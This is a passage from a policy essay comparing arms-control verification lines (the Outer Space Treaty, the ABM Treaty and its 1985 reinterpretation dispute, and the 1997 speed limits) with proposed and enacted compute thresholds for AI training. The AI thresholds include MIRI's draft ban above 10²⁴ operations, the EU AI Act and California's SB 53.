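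His legal argument was that the Soviet Union had agreed "not to place warheads in full orbit", and that this was only a fraction of an orbit. Edward Welsh, who ran the White House space council's staff, objected the next day, pointing out that Article IV does not mention a full orbit. He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it is brought down early. Members of Congress were angry too, and some State Department officials privately agreed that the treaty was not limited to full orbits.

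Welsh was right about the physics. The Soviet vehicle needed an engine to bring it down because it was in orbit. But he accepted that the tests were legal if the vehicles carried no nuclear warhead, and the United States had no evidence that they carried one.

Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, preferred to rely on the absence of a warhead. He argued that the drafters wanted to stop states from keeping bombs overhead as a peacetime threat, and that FOBS, like an ordinary missile, would carry its warhead into space only in a war. He also warned against putting too much weight on whether a vehicle completed a full orbit. The Soviet vehicle could clearly circle the Earth several times, and American officials had not decided what they would say if it did so without any sign of a warhead.

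The State Department went further than Keeny. Its 10 November cable to embassies said that even a test with a live warhead would be legal, because the warhead would not complete an orbit. It also said the treaty would not stop the United States from deploying the same weapon. The Space Review suggests that the administration chose this reading mainly because it needed Soviet help to finish the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

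The Soviet Union exploited the line, but it may not have designed the tests to exploit it. The tests began four months before the treaty opened for signature, and a flight of almost one orbit also brought the vehicle down on Soviet territory, where engineers could recover it. The American reading of the treaty mattered more than the tests, because it allowed a state to finish the weapon and put it on alert. The Soviet Union did so in 1969 and kept the system into the early 1980s.

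In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in SALT II to draw the line earlier, at development. The treaty banned developing, testing and deploying fractional orbital missiles, but it never took effect. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a missile that could apparently attack by a similar route, and the State Department did not accuse Russia of violating Article IV.

### Golden Dome and other conventional weapons

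The treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, which matters more now that the United States plans to put interceptors there. They are part of Golden Dome, a missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes them as satellites that would ram ballistic missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning. An interceptor is useful only when it is near the launch, so the system could need thousands, according to Scoles's *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (2026).

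Article IV allows these interceptors because they would destroy missiles by collision. The former Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have banned them at the development stage.

By August 2026, 12 contractors had passed ground tests, the first of four stages in a prize competition. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that flight tests will begin in 2027, when each team must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The Space Force will pay $126 million to each team that succeeds and another $40 million to the first to do so. It will order a full set of interceptors only if officials judge the idea feasible.

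The Pentagon hopes to have a first version of Golden Dome working by the summer of 2028, mainly by connecting existing systems, and to finish the full system by 2035. The program's director estimates the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of everything in Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Congress has not settled the funding for 2027, and in November Senate appropriators criticised the Pentagon for relying too heavily on one-time money (DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026)).

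Russia may also have conventional weapons in orbit. Li (2026) warns in *Could Russia Be Poised to Use an On-Orbit Weapon* that the Russian satellite Cosmos 2612 was moving towards an American-registered commercial satellite that supports Ukraine. Article IV would not prohibit Russia from keeping a conventional weapon in orbit, though an attack could break other rules of international law. If armed satellites become common, observers will also find it harder to notice one that carries a nuclear warhead.

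### The pledges against destructive tests

Some governments have tried to restrict anti-satellite weapons at the testing stage. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The following April the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made this pledge, including every member of the European Union.

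Other governments can easily check compliance with the pledge because radar can detect the debris from a destroyed satellite. But a state that keeps the pledge may still build the missile, fire it at an empty point in space, or practise against satellites with jammers and lasers. The pledge is also voluntary. Of the four states that have destroyed a satellite in this way (the United States, Russia, China and India), only the United States has made it.

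### One launch from a breach

In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites. Putin denied it. Porteous describes developing this weapon as a violation of the treaty, but under the wording of Article IV and the American reading of 1967, Russia would violate the treaty only if it put the weapon in space.

American suspicion centred on Cosmos 2553, which Russia launched in February 2022 into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres high that no other working spacecraft used. Russia said the satellite was testing how electronics withstand radiation. Mallory Stewart, a senior State Department official, replied that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated tests Russia described, according to the Secure World Foundation, an American space policy group. But no US official had claimed that the satellite carried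 a nuclear weapon (Breaking Defense, *Is Russia's Cosmos 2553 satellite a test*, 2024). Using the satellite to test parts for such a weapon would have been as legal as the Soviet tests of the 1960s.

On 24 April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. CSIS's *The Nuclear Option* (2024) notes that the text would have called on states "not to develop" nuclear weapons specifically designed for orbit. It would therefore have asked states to stop much earlier than Article IV does. Russia and China had wanted the resolution to cover all weapons in space.

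The allegation became more urgent in November 2026. German news reports, summarised in Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026), said that Germany's armed forces and foreign intelligence service believe Russia may put a nuclear device in orbit. *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* (Cole, 2026) adds that Russia had reportedly assembled the satellite with its warhead several years earlier and could launch it within 60 days. The Kremlin dismissed the reports. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, told Cole he did not think there was evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit.

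If the German reports are right, Russia has had a finished weapon for years without breaking Article IV. Other governments would see the launch but might not know what the rocket carried until the weapon was ready to use. More than 13,000 satellites now operate in low orbits. The ban is easy to define, but it gives very little warning of a weapon that needs only one launch.

A ban on development would apply sooner than a ban on deployment, but without access to Russian factories an accuser would have to rely on secret intelligence, which Russia could deny. Porteous suggests advance notice of nuclear payloads and inspections in orbit, with sensors that would reveal only whether a satellite carried nuclear material. Porteous says modern sensors can detect such material from "significant distances" but gives no example. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so an inspecting satellite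 would probably have to fly very close. Inspectors could check a payload far more easily before launch, but governments would then have to let foreigners examine their spy satellites, which Kennedy's advisers feared in 1962.

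## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: a line drawn at field testing

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 stopped weapons at a much earlier stage of development than the Outer Space Treaty does. The United States and the Soviet Union could research space-based missile defences but could not test them in space. American officials spent years in the 1980s arguing about where permitted research ended.

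The treaty limited defences because each superpower deterred the other by threatening to retaliate. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through. A Soviet defence system around Moscow had already helped persuade the United States to put several warheads on each of its missiles. De Tar (1988) writes in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* that the treaty "ratifies" the balance of terror because it keeps both countries vulnerable. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

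### What Article V banned

Article I of the treaty barred each side from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Article III let each side keep two small defensive sites with at most 100 interceptor missiles each, and a 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. Under Article V, each side also promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" any ABM system or component based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

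Negotiators made the ban on mobile systems start before deployment because these systems could spread faster than fixed ones. A fixed defence needs huge radars, which take years to build in plain view. A government could make mobile launchers in factories and send them across the country within months, and weapons in orbit would cover the whole country from the start. If the ban had begun at deployment, the other side would have had little time to respond. Arms controllers called such a sudden deployment "breakout".

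| Type of defence | Laboratory research | Field testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, using the interceptors and radars of 1972 | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | One site, up to 100 interceptors |
| Fixed on land, using new technology such as lasers | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Banned unless both sides amended the treaty |
| Mobile or in space, using interceptors and radars | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
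| Mobile or in space, using new technology | Allowed | Disputed from 1985 | Banned |

### Why development began at the field test

The treaty doesn't define "develop" and places no limit on research. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development would start when field testing began on "either a prototype or breadboard model". A breadboard model is a rough working version of a device that engineers build to check whether the parts work before designing the finished product. Anything that stayed in the laboratory, including tests, was legal.

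This line falls later than the OECD's, which counts building a prototype indoors as experimental development. Smith said verification was an important reason for drawing it there. The treaty had no inspectors, so each side relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, and Article XII forbade the other to interfere with them. Satellites can't see laser work inside a building, but a field test needs an open range and a target, and the equipment usually sends radio signals that others can intercept.

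Smith told the senators that the Soviet delegation understood the word in the same way, but the two governments never signed a definition. They agreed during the talks that the limits would not apply to "adjuncts", devices that help an ABM component but can't replace it. An observer could therefore detect a test and still not know whether it was legal, because that depended on what the device could do.

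### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Outside observation worked well for large, slow projects. In mid-1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, where they would be little use for directing a defence of the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar faced north-east, across Siberia.

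Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and the treaty allowed such radars anywhere. The United States pointed out that it looked like other Soviet early-warning radars and filled a gap in their coverage. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group from the US Congress visit. The visitors found an unfinished shell with ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blast, which suggested that it was not designed to direct a battle. The builders had probably chosen the site to save money, because covering the same gap legally would have taken one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia.

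In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty. The Americans had found the violation years before the radar could have worked, but the dispute took six years to settle. The rule on location was clear enough, but the treaty made an exception for one purpose, and the Soviet Union claimed that the exception covered its radar.

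### The broad reading of 1985

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His government set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which studied lasers, beams of fast-moving particles and small rockets that would wait in orbit. Much of this equipment would have to work in space, so the programme would eventually conflict with Article V.

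On 6 October 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts". *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) reports that the announcement surprised Secretary of State George Shultz. It also dismayed Congress and the NATO allies. Eight days later Shultz announced a compromise. He called the new reading "fully justified" but said SDI would keep to the old one.

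No SDI project was due to leave the research stage until the early 1990s, so the government had no immediate use for the new reading. *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish, 1986) suggests that the Pentagon was thinking of the coming Geneva summit. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had written to Reagan urging him not to accept limits on SDI based on the narrow reading, and Reagan was less likely to accept them if he had already adopted the broad reading.

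Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the legal case. Article II defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", followed by the words "currently consisting of" and a list of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer treated that list as part of the definition. Lasers aren't on it, so on his reading a laser in orbit was not an "ABM system" and Article V did not apply to it.

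He then turned to Agreed Statement D, which the negotiators initialled on the day the treaty was signed. It requires the two sides to discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if these "are created in the future". Sofaer argued that this was the treaty's only rule on new technology. In his reading, it restricted deployment and seemed to imply that each side was free to create such systems first. He added that if Article II already covered lasers, Article III would forbid deploying them and the statement would be redundant.

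Sofaer's last argument drew on the secret records of the negotiations, in which Soviet diplomats had resisted American proposals to limit technologies that nobody could yet describe. If the Soviets had never accepted such a limit, he argued, the United States was not bound by it either.

### The case against the broad reading

Harbour answers the first argument by noting that a phrase after a comma, such as "currently consisting of", normally adds information rather than narrowing the meaning. The word "currently" also implies that the list might change. Agreed Statement D calls the new devices "ABM systems", which would make no sense if the term covered only the equipment of 1972.

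The statement's opening words tie it to Article III, which deals with fixed sites on land. Both sides could develop and test new technology at such sites, so the phrase "created in the future" fits the narrow reading too. The statement is not redundant, because it supplies a test for which new devices count: those "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars. The negotiators had also agreed on it before they settled the wording of Article III.

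Irish is less certain about the text. He points out that if the drafters had wanted to include future technology, they could easily have said so plainly. John Rhinelander, the American delegation's lawyer, explained that the word "currently" was there to include it, but Irish is not persuaded. He still thinks the narrow reading is probably right, because a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race would fail if it covered only the weapons of its own day.

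The records of the talks remove most of the remaining doubt, though Sofaer had relied on them. In September 1971 an American negotiator, Sidney Graybeal, asked his Soviet counterpart Viktor Karpov whether the ban on mobile systems covered "any type of present or future components". Karpov agreed that it did. That December the American Raymond Garthoff proposed the word "currently", explaining that both sides knew there could be future systems, and the Soviet delegation accepted it the next day. The Soviets had objected to a different proposal, which would have banned deploying new technology at fixed sites.

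Sofaer replied that Karpov might have meant only better radars and faster interceptors. But in 1987 he conceded that both sides had believed Articles I, II and III together barred the deployment of devices based on new principles. It is hard to see how "ABM systems" could include lasers in those articles and exclude them in Article V.

Rhinelander also asked why the Soviet Union would have signed the treaty that Sofaer described. As Irish reports the argument, the Soviet strength in 1972 was in building existing defences in large numbers, and the American strength was in inventing new ones. Under the broad reading, the Soviet Union would have permanently given up its advantage and left the American one largely untouched. Of the senior American negotiators, only Paul Nitze supported the broad reading, and he had defended the narrow one in a speech as recently as May 1985.

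Even if Sofaer's broad reading had prevailed, it would not have covered the weapons that SDI hoped to deploy first, which were rockets that would orbit the Earth and ram Soviet missiles. They had infrared sensors and no nuclear warhead, but they were still interceptor missiles, which Article II lists by name. Nitze himself said that the broad reading did not cover them.

### How Congress settled the dispute

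Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied what the government had told the Senate in 1972. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had answered a question about lasers by writing that the treaty banned the development and testing of ABM systems in space. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, had opposed it because it would stop the United States from testing a space-based laser. Sofaer had claimed that the 1972 hearings supported the broad reading, but he withdrew the claim and blamed young lawyers on his staff.

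He then argued that such explanations bind a president only under strict conditions, for example if the Senate generally understood them and relied on them when it voted. This turned a dispute about lasers into one about the Senate's power over treaties, so the government lost support among senators who had no strong view on missile defence.

Nunn and Senator Carl Levin used the budget to hold SDI to the narrow reading. After a long Republican filibuster, Congress passed a law in late 1987 that limited SDI to tests the Pentagon had described as complying with that reading. According to Harbour, a compromise left the law's connection with the treaty implicit, so the government never had to admit that it had been wrong. Congress renewed the restriction in the following years. In May 1988 the Senate also attached a condition to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, barring presidents from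 later reinterpreting it in ways that contradicted what officials had told senators. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

Congress could enforce the narrow reading of the treaty because field tests are expensive and the Pentagon had to describe them in advance to get the money. But the Pentagon still judged for itself, in secret, whether each test complied. Soviet leaders had no power over the programme comparable to that of Congress.

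### Testing just below the line

The Pentagon sorted its lawful work into three groups. The first was research that stopped short of field-testing a prototype or breadboard model. The second, which caused most of the trouble, was field tests of devices that the Pentagon did not consider ABM components, because they were only parts of one, only adjuncts, or too weak to do a component's job. The third was tests of fixed, land-based ABM components at agreed ranges.

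The Delta 180 experiment shows how this worked. In September 1986 a Delta rocket put two satellites into orbit, and one homed in on the other and destroyed it. The target was firing its engine to imitate a rising Soviet missile. The Pentagon could say that the attacking satellite was not an ABM component because it reached only about 3 kilometres a second, when a working interceptor would need between 5 and 10, and because it relied on the target to broadcast its position and carry a large radar reflector.

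Both reasons were true, but the programme's director compared the target to the upper stage of a Soviet missile, and the treaty banned tests in space against anything that flew like one. The Soviet Union reportedly complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance. The engineers had learned a lot about homing in on an accelerating target, and they could develop a faster rocket separately.

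The Pentagon used similar reasoning elsewhere. It called an infrared telescope in a converted airliner an "adjunct", arguing that it covered too small a patch of sky to replace a radar. It planned to launch interceptors designed for orbit from a test range on land and let them fall back, so that they would never be "space-based". For Zenith Star, a large laser due to fire at rockets from orbit in the late 1990s, a 1988 memorandum argued that the targets would accelerate downwards, whereas missiles accelerate upwards, and that the laser turned slowly and had batteries that lasted half an hour.

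Some of the Pentagon's arguments for these exemptions were much better than others, but all of them relied on details that outsiders could not observe. Soviet satellites could see a big laser in orbit, but not how long its batteries lasted or whether technicians could fit a faster turning mechanism. Smith had chosen the field test because outsiders could observe it. Brent Scowcroft, later President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, suggested asking whether the United States would object if the Soviet Union ran the same test, a standard that Zenith Star would have failed.

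### Reykjavik and the meaning of "laboratory"

In October 1986, a month after Delta 180, Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland. They discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles, and even all nuclear weapons. Both were willing to keep the ABM Treaty for another ten years, but the talks failed over what the United States could do in those years. Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory, while Reagan insisted on the right to test under the broad reading and eventually to deploy a defence.

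Both leaders' positions departed from the line drawn in 1972. The narrow reading of the treaty allowed experiments in space as long as they did not involve ABM components, and Gorbachev's strict laboratory rule would have banned many of those. Reagan's position would have allowed tests of complete laser weapons in orbit. The leaders could have sought a compromise, such as a list of permitted experiments, but they did not seriously explore one.

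Accepting a stricter line might have limited SDI less than Reagan feared. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became defense secretary, made a classified study of the SDI test plans and concluded that the programme could stay within the narrow reading and still answer every scientific question then known to affect its feasibility. That reading was looser than the laboratory rule Gorbachev had asked for, so Carter's study doesn't prove that the laboratory rule would have been harmless.

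The disagreement held up a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons for nearly three more years. In September 1989 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the two sides settle the ABM question first, but warned it might leave the new treaty if the United States violated the ABM Treaty under the narrow reading.

### Proposals for numerical limits

By 1990 arms control specialists were proposing to replace arguments about "components" with numerical limits. The ABM Treaty already contained one such limit, which restricted large radars of the most capable type if their average power multiplied by their antenna area exceeded three million watt-square metres.

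For lasers the natural measure is brightness, meaning how much power the laser can concentrate in a narrow cone. For a perfect beam it is roughly

$$B \approx \frac{P A}{\lambda^2}$$

where $P$ is the power, $A$ the area of the mirror and $\lambda$ the wavelength. Zenith Star was to have about two megawatts, a mirror four metres across and a wavelength of nearly three micrometres. This gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts per steradian (the unit for the width of a cone), and somewhat less for a real beam.

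Specialists estimated that a laser defence against missiles with protective coatings would need a brightness of about 10²², while a limit of 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ would keep a laser from shooting down even one unprotected missile. Lasers for communication and similar work generally need only millionths or billionths of a weapon's brightness. A government could therefore set the limit low without harming civilian users, and even a tenfold error in measuring a rival's laser would rarely matter.

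Other proposals would have limited rockets in orbit to speeds below one or two kilometres a second, and mirrors in space to diameters below two or three metres. The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope, at 2.4 metres, would fit only under the three-metre limit. Some specialists wanted two thresholds, a low one above which a government would have to give notice and answer questions, and a much higher one above which the activity would be banned.

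Infrared sensors were harder to limit. A satellite that tracks warheads needs a mirror about as large as one used for astronomy or for following spacecraft, and differs in its detectors and computers. Unlike a radar, such a sensor also gives off no signal. No single number separated the dangerous sensors from the useful ones, so the proposals combined notices, data exchanges and rules for keeping sensors away from missile defence tests.

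### The speed limits of 1997

Governments eventually negotiated a numerical line for a different problem. The treaty did not limit defences against shorter-range missiles, such as those Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991. But Article VI forbade either side to give these "theatre" defences the ability to stop strategic missiles, the long-range kind that threatened the superpowers, or to test them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define a strategic missile, and one Soviet submarine missile that counted as strategic in 1972 had a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres, so a defence against it might have broken the treaty.

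The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes the two sides' positions in the talks, which began in 1993. The United States wanted the treaty to cover an interceptor only if it had hit a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. The Chinese missile's peak speed is about 5, and strategic missiles reach at least 7. Russia wanted to set the target speed at 3, limit the interceptor's own speed to 3 as well, and count a system's potential capabilities even if nobody had tested them.

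An interceptor's speed determines how much ground one launcher can protect. In five minutes, a rocket flying at 3 kilometres a second covers 900 kilometres, and one flying at 4.5 kilometres a second covers 1,350. If the protected area grows with the square of that distance, the faster rocket defends more than twice as much territory. Russia feared that enough fast interceptors, in the right places, would amount to a national defence.

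The two governments signed a compromise in September 1997, together with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. It barred testing theatre defences against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or had a range above 3,500 kilometres. Any further restrictions depended on the interceptor's speed.

| System | Interceptor speed | Treatment under the 1997 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The US Army's THAAD | About 2.8 km/s | Complies automatically if its test targets stay within the limits |
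| The US Navy's Theater Wide system | Just under 4.5 km/s | Must respect the same limits on targets, and each country judges for itself whether its system complies with the treaty |
| Any theatre interceptor in space | Counts as more than 3 km/s | Banned |

The speed of 3 kilometres a second therefore separated two sets of rules, though some critics mistook it for a maximum. Parties with faster systems still had to check them against a secret 1978 agreement on what "in an ABM mode" meant. The parties also promised to give notice of certain tests and to exchange technical data every year, including the highest speed each interceptor had demonstrated.

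The numerical limits were enough to decide the easy cases. If the Army fired THAAD at a target with a speed of 4.9 kilometres a second and a range of 3,400 kilometres, nobody had to ask what the system was for. If the target moved at 5.5 kilometres a second, THAAD would have lost its automatic exemption. Radars can measure both speeds, and a test range is hard to hide.

Russia's original objection was harder to meet, because an interceptor that has only hit slow targets may still hit a fast one. The agreements dealt with this mainly by stating the principle that theatre defences would not pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's nuclear forces, but they set no numerical threshold for such a threat. The best argument for a line based on testing is that an untested capability is worth less to a cautious general, but Russian planners had to consider how American systems might improve.

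Some American critics thought the agreements were too restrictive. According to the Congressional Research Service, they feared that engineers would "dumb down" new systems to avoid long arguments with Russia. In one document the United States stated that it had no plans for certain activities, such as building land-based theatre interceptors that flew faster than 5.5 kilometres a second. The United States could change this statement at any time, but critics expected officials to treat it as a ban. The Clinton administration answered that the agreements would not impede any of its six main programmes. Other critics complained that the agreements allowed too much missile defence and so weakened the ABM Treaty.

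Many Republicans objected mainly to keeping the ABM Treaty in force, because it prevented a national missile defence against countries such as North Korea. President Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, and they never took effect.

### The American withdrawal

The limits on testing helped to end the treaty. President George W. Bush took office in 2001 wanting a national missile defence, and his Pentagon planned to test many kinds of equipment before choosing a design. That October, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced that he had postponed several tests because they might break the treaty. In one, a Navy ship's radar would have tracked a long-range missile, which raised the question of whether the radar counted as a sea-based ABM component.

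Article XV let either side leave the treaty with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states, and the treaty ended the following June. Within days the Pentagon began work on interceptor silos in Alaska.

Rumsfeld's decision to postpone the tests is good evidence that the line still restrained the United States after 29 years, even though the Bush administration disliked it. The administration also gave this restraint as one of its reasons for leaving the treaty. A ban that begins at the field test interferes with a programme years before there is a weapon to deploy, so a government that has decided to build the weapon has to break the rule or withdraw early. The Bush administration withdrew openly, and Russia had six months' warning before the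 first test that the treaty would have banned.

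## Limiting AI by the size of a training run

The 1997 limits on missile defence tests relied on speeds that a radar could measure. The nearest equivalent in AI is training compute, the number of operations in a training run. An inspector can work it out from the number of weights in the model and the number of training tokens, or by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran. If the developer's records are accurate, the two answers should roughly agree.

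Developers must reserve thousands of chips for weeks to do a large training run, so they have to plan it in advance, and a government can demand notice before it starts. The chips also come from very few factories. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. They compare their proposed limit on training to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the superpowers capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

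The comparison is imperfect because a training run of a fixed size produces a better model each year as researchers improve their methods, while a 150-kiloton bomb is as destructive today as it was in 1974. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the number of operations used in training instead.

### A ban above 10²⁴ operations

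The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to threaten human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The table lists the draft's rules and how long 16 H100 chips would take to complete a training run of each size.

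| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned | More than 5 years |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Banned | More than 6 months |

The ban would cover far more than the largest projects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the biggest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit of 10²⁴. At roughly $3 an hour for an H100, a run at the limit costs about $2 million, which means many companies and universities could afford to break the rule.

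Before a run in the middle band, a developer would have to let officials examine all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only methods on an approved list. A technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities, and could make exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology.

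Like treaties that judge purpose, the draft refers to a developer's aim. Unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A developer could not use the defence that American officials used when they copied a Soviet bomblet, that their motive was harmless.

### The sixteen-chip rule

A cap on training does little if developers can hide the chips. The draft therefore requires every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be at a declared site that is open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals. The limit is twice the one in the 2025 book behind the proposal, according to the online text at If Anyone Builds It.

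The case for 16 rests on how long a hidden cluster of that size would take to do something dangerous. The time for a run is

$$t = \frac{C}{n\,p\,u}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $n$ the number of chips, $p$ each chip's top speed and $u$ the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If it achieves 40% of that, 16 of them perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ a second. They reach 10²² in 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days, and 10²⁴ in about five years.

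So a small hidden cluster could complete a run that should have had approval, but a banned run would take so long that a cheat would probably give up or buy more chips. The margin depends on how fast the chips are assumed to run. Scher and colleagues assume 50% of top speed and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on these chips, and get 7.3 days for the first run and two years for the second. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so switching to 8-bit doesn't reduce a run's total, but it does shorten the run.

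Large data centres present the opposite problem. The largest known one has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At 40% of top speed, it could in theory perform 10²⁴ operations in under half an hour. A government that expelled inspectors could pass the limit the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but their proposal leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using existing models, and relies on other governments to react quickly.

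### Thresholds that trigger duties

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the compute thresholds already in law, none of which bans anything, and finds that all of them impose obligations on developers once training compute passes a certain level.

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations over all of a model's training. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate other models, according to the Commission's guidelines (copy published by PPC Land, 2025). Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*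 (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests three weeks later.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. These developers must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

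A mistake in one of these thresholds does limited damage. If the number is too low, developers of some harmless models have extra paperwork. A mistake in the threshold for a ban can do more damage, because a threshold that is too low stops useful work and one that is too high may permit the system the ban was meant to prevent.

Legal compute thresholds go out of date in two ways. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a line meant for a handful of models soon catches many. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would pass the European threshold within months. Experts and governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Better methods also let models below the line do what once took a model above it. The Commission can deal with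 those models by designating them individually, but a ban based only on size would miss them.

### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

Suppose methods improve by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years, a run of $C$ operations produces as good a model as a run of $C g^t$ would have produced at the start. A capped run therefore matches one ten times larger after

$$t_{10} = \frac{1}{\log_{10} g}$$

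years. If methods improve threefold a year, this takes 2.1 years. After 4.2 years the gain is a hundredfold. A lawful run of 10²⁴ operations would then match a run of 10²⁶ with the original methods, and a run of 10²², which needs no approval at all, would match one that the agreement originally banned.

Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates vary enormously, partly because they measure different things:

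- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, uses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed data.
- Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates but relies mainly on the compute needed to run a model, not to train it.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to test scores, training compute and release dates.
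- Anson Ho gives a personal best guess for all stages of training in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the smallest run that has reached each level of ability and tracks how that size falls over time.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time until a capped run matches one ten times larger |
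|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 4.9 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× (probably 2× to 50×) | 1 year |
| MIRI | 20× (probably 2× to 200×) | 9 months |

A regulator needs to know how quickly the compute required for a known ability falls, and MIRI's measure comes closest to this. But it may overstate how fast a worldwide cap would lose its effect. Developers probably caught up in recent years partly by copying stronger models, and they would run out of stronger models to copy if nobody could train new ones.

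Some improvements also help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for larger runs, part of the measured progress came from making runs bigger, which a cap would prevent. The evidence is thin because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the study extrapolates to 10²³.

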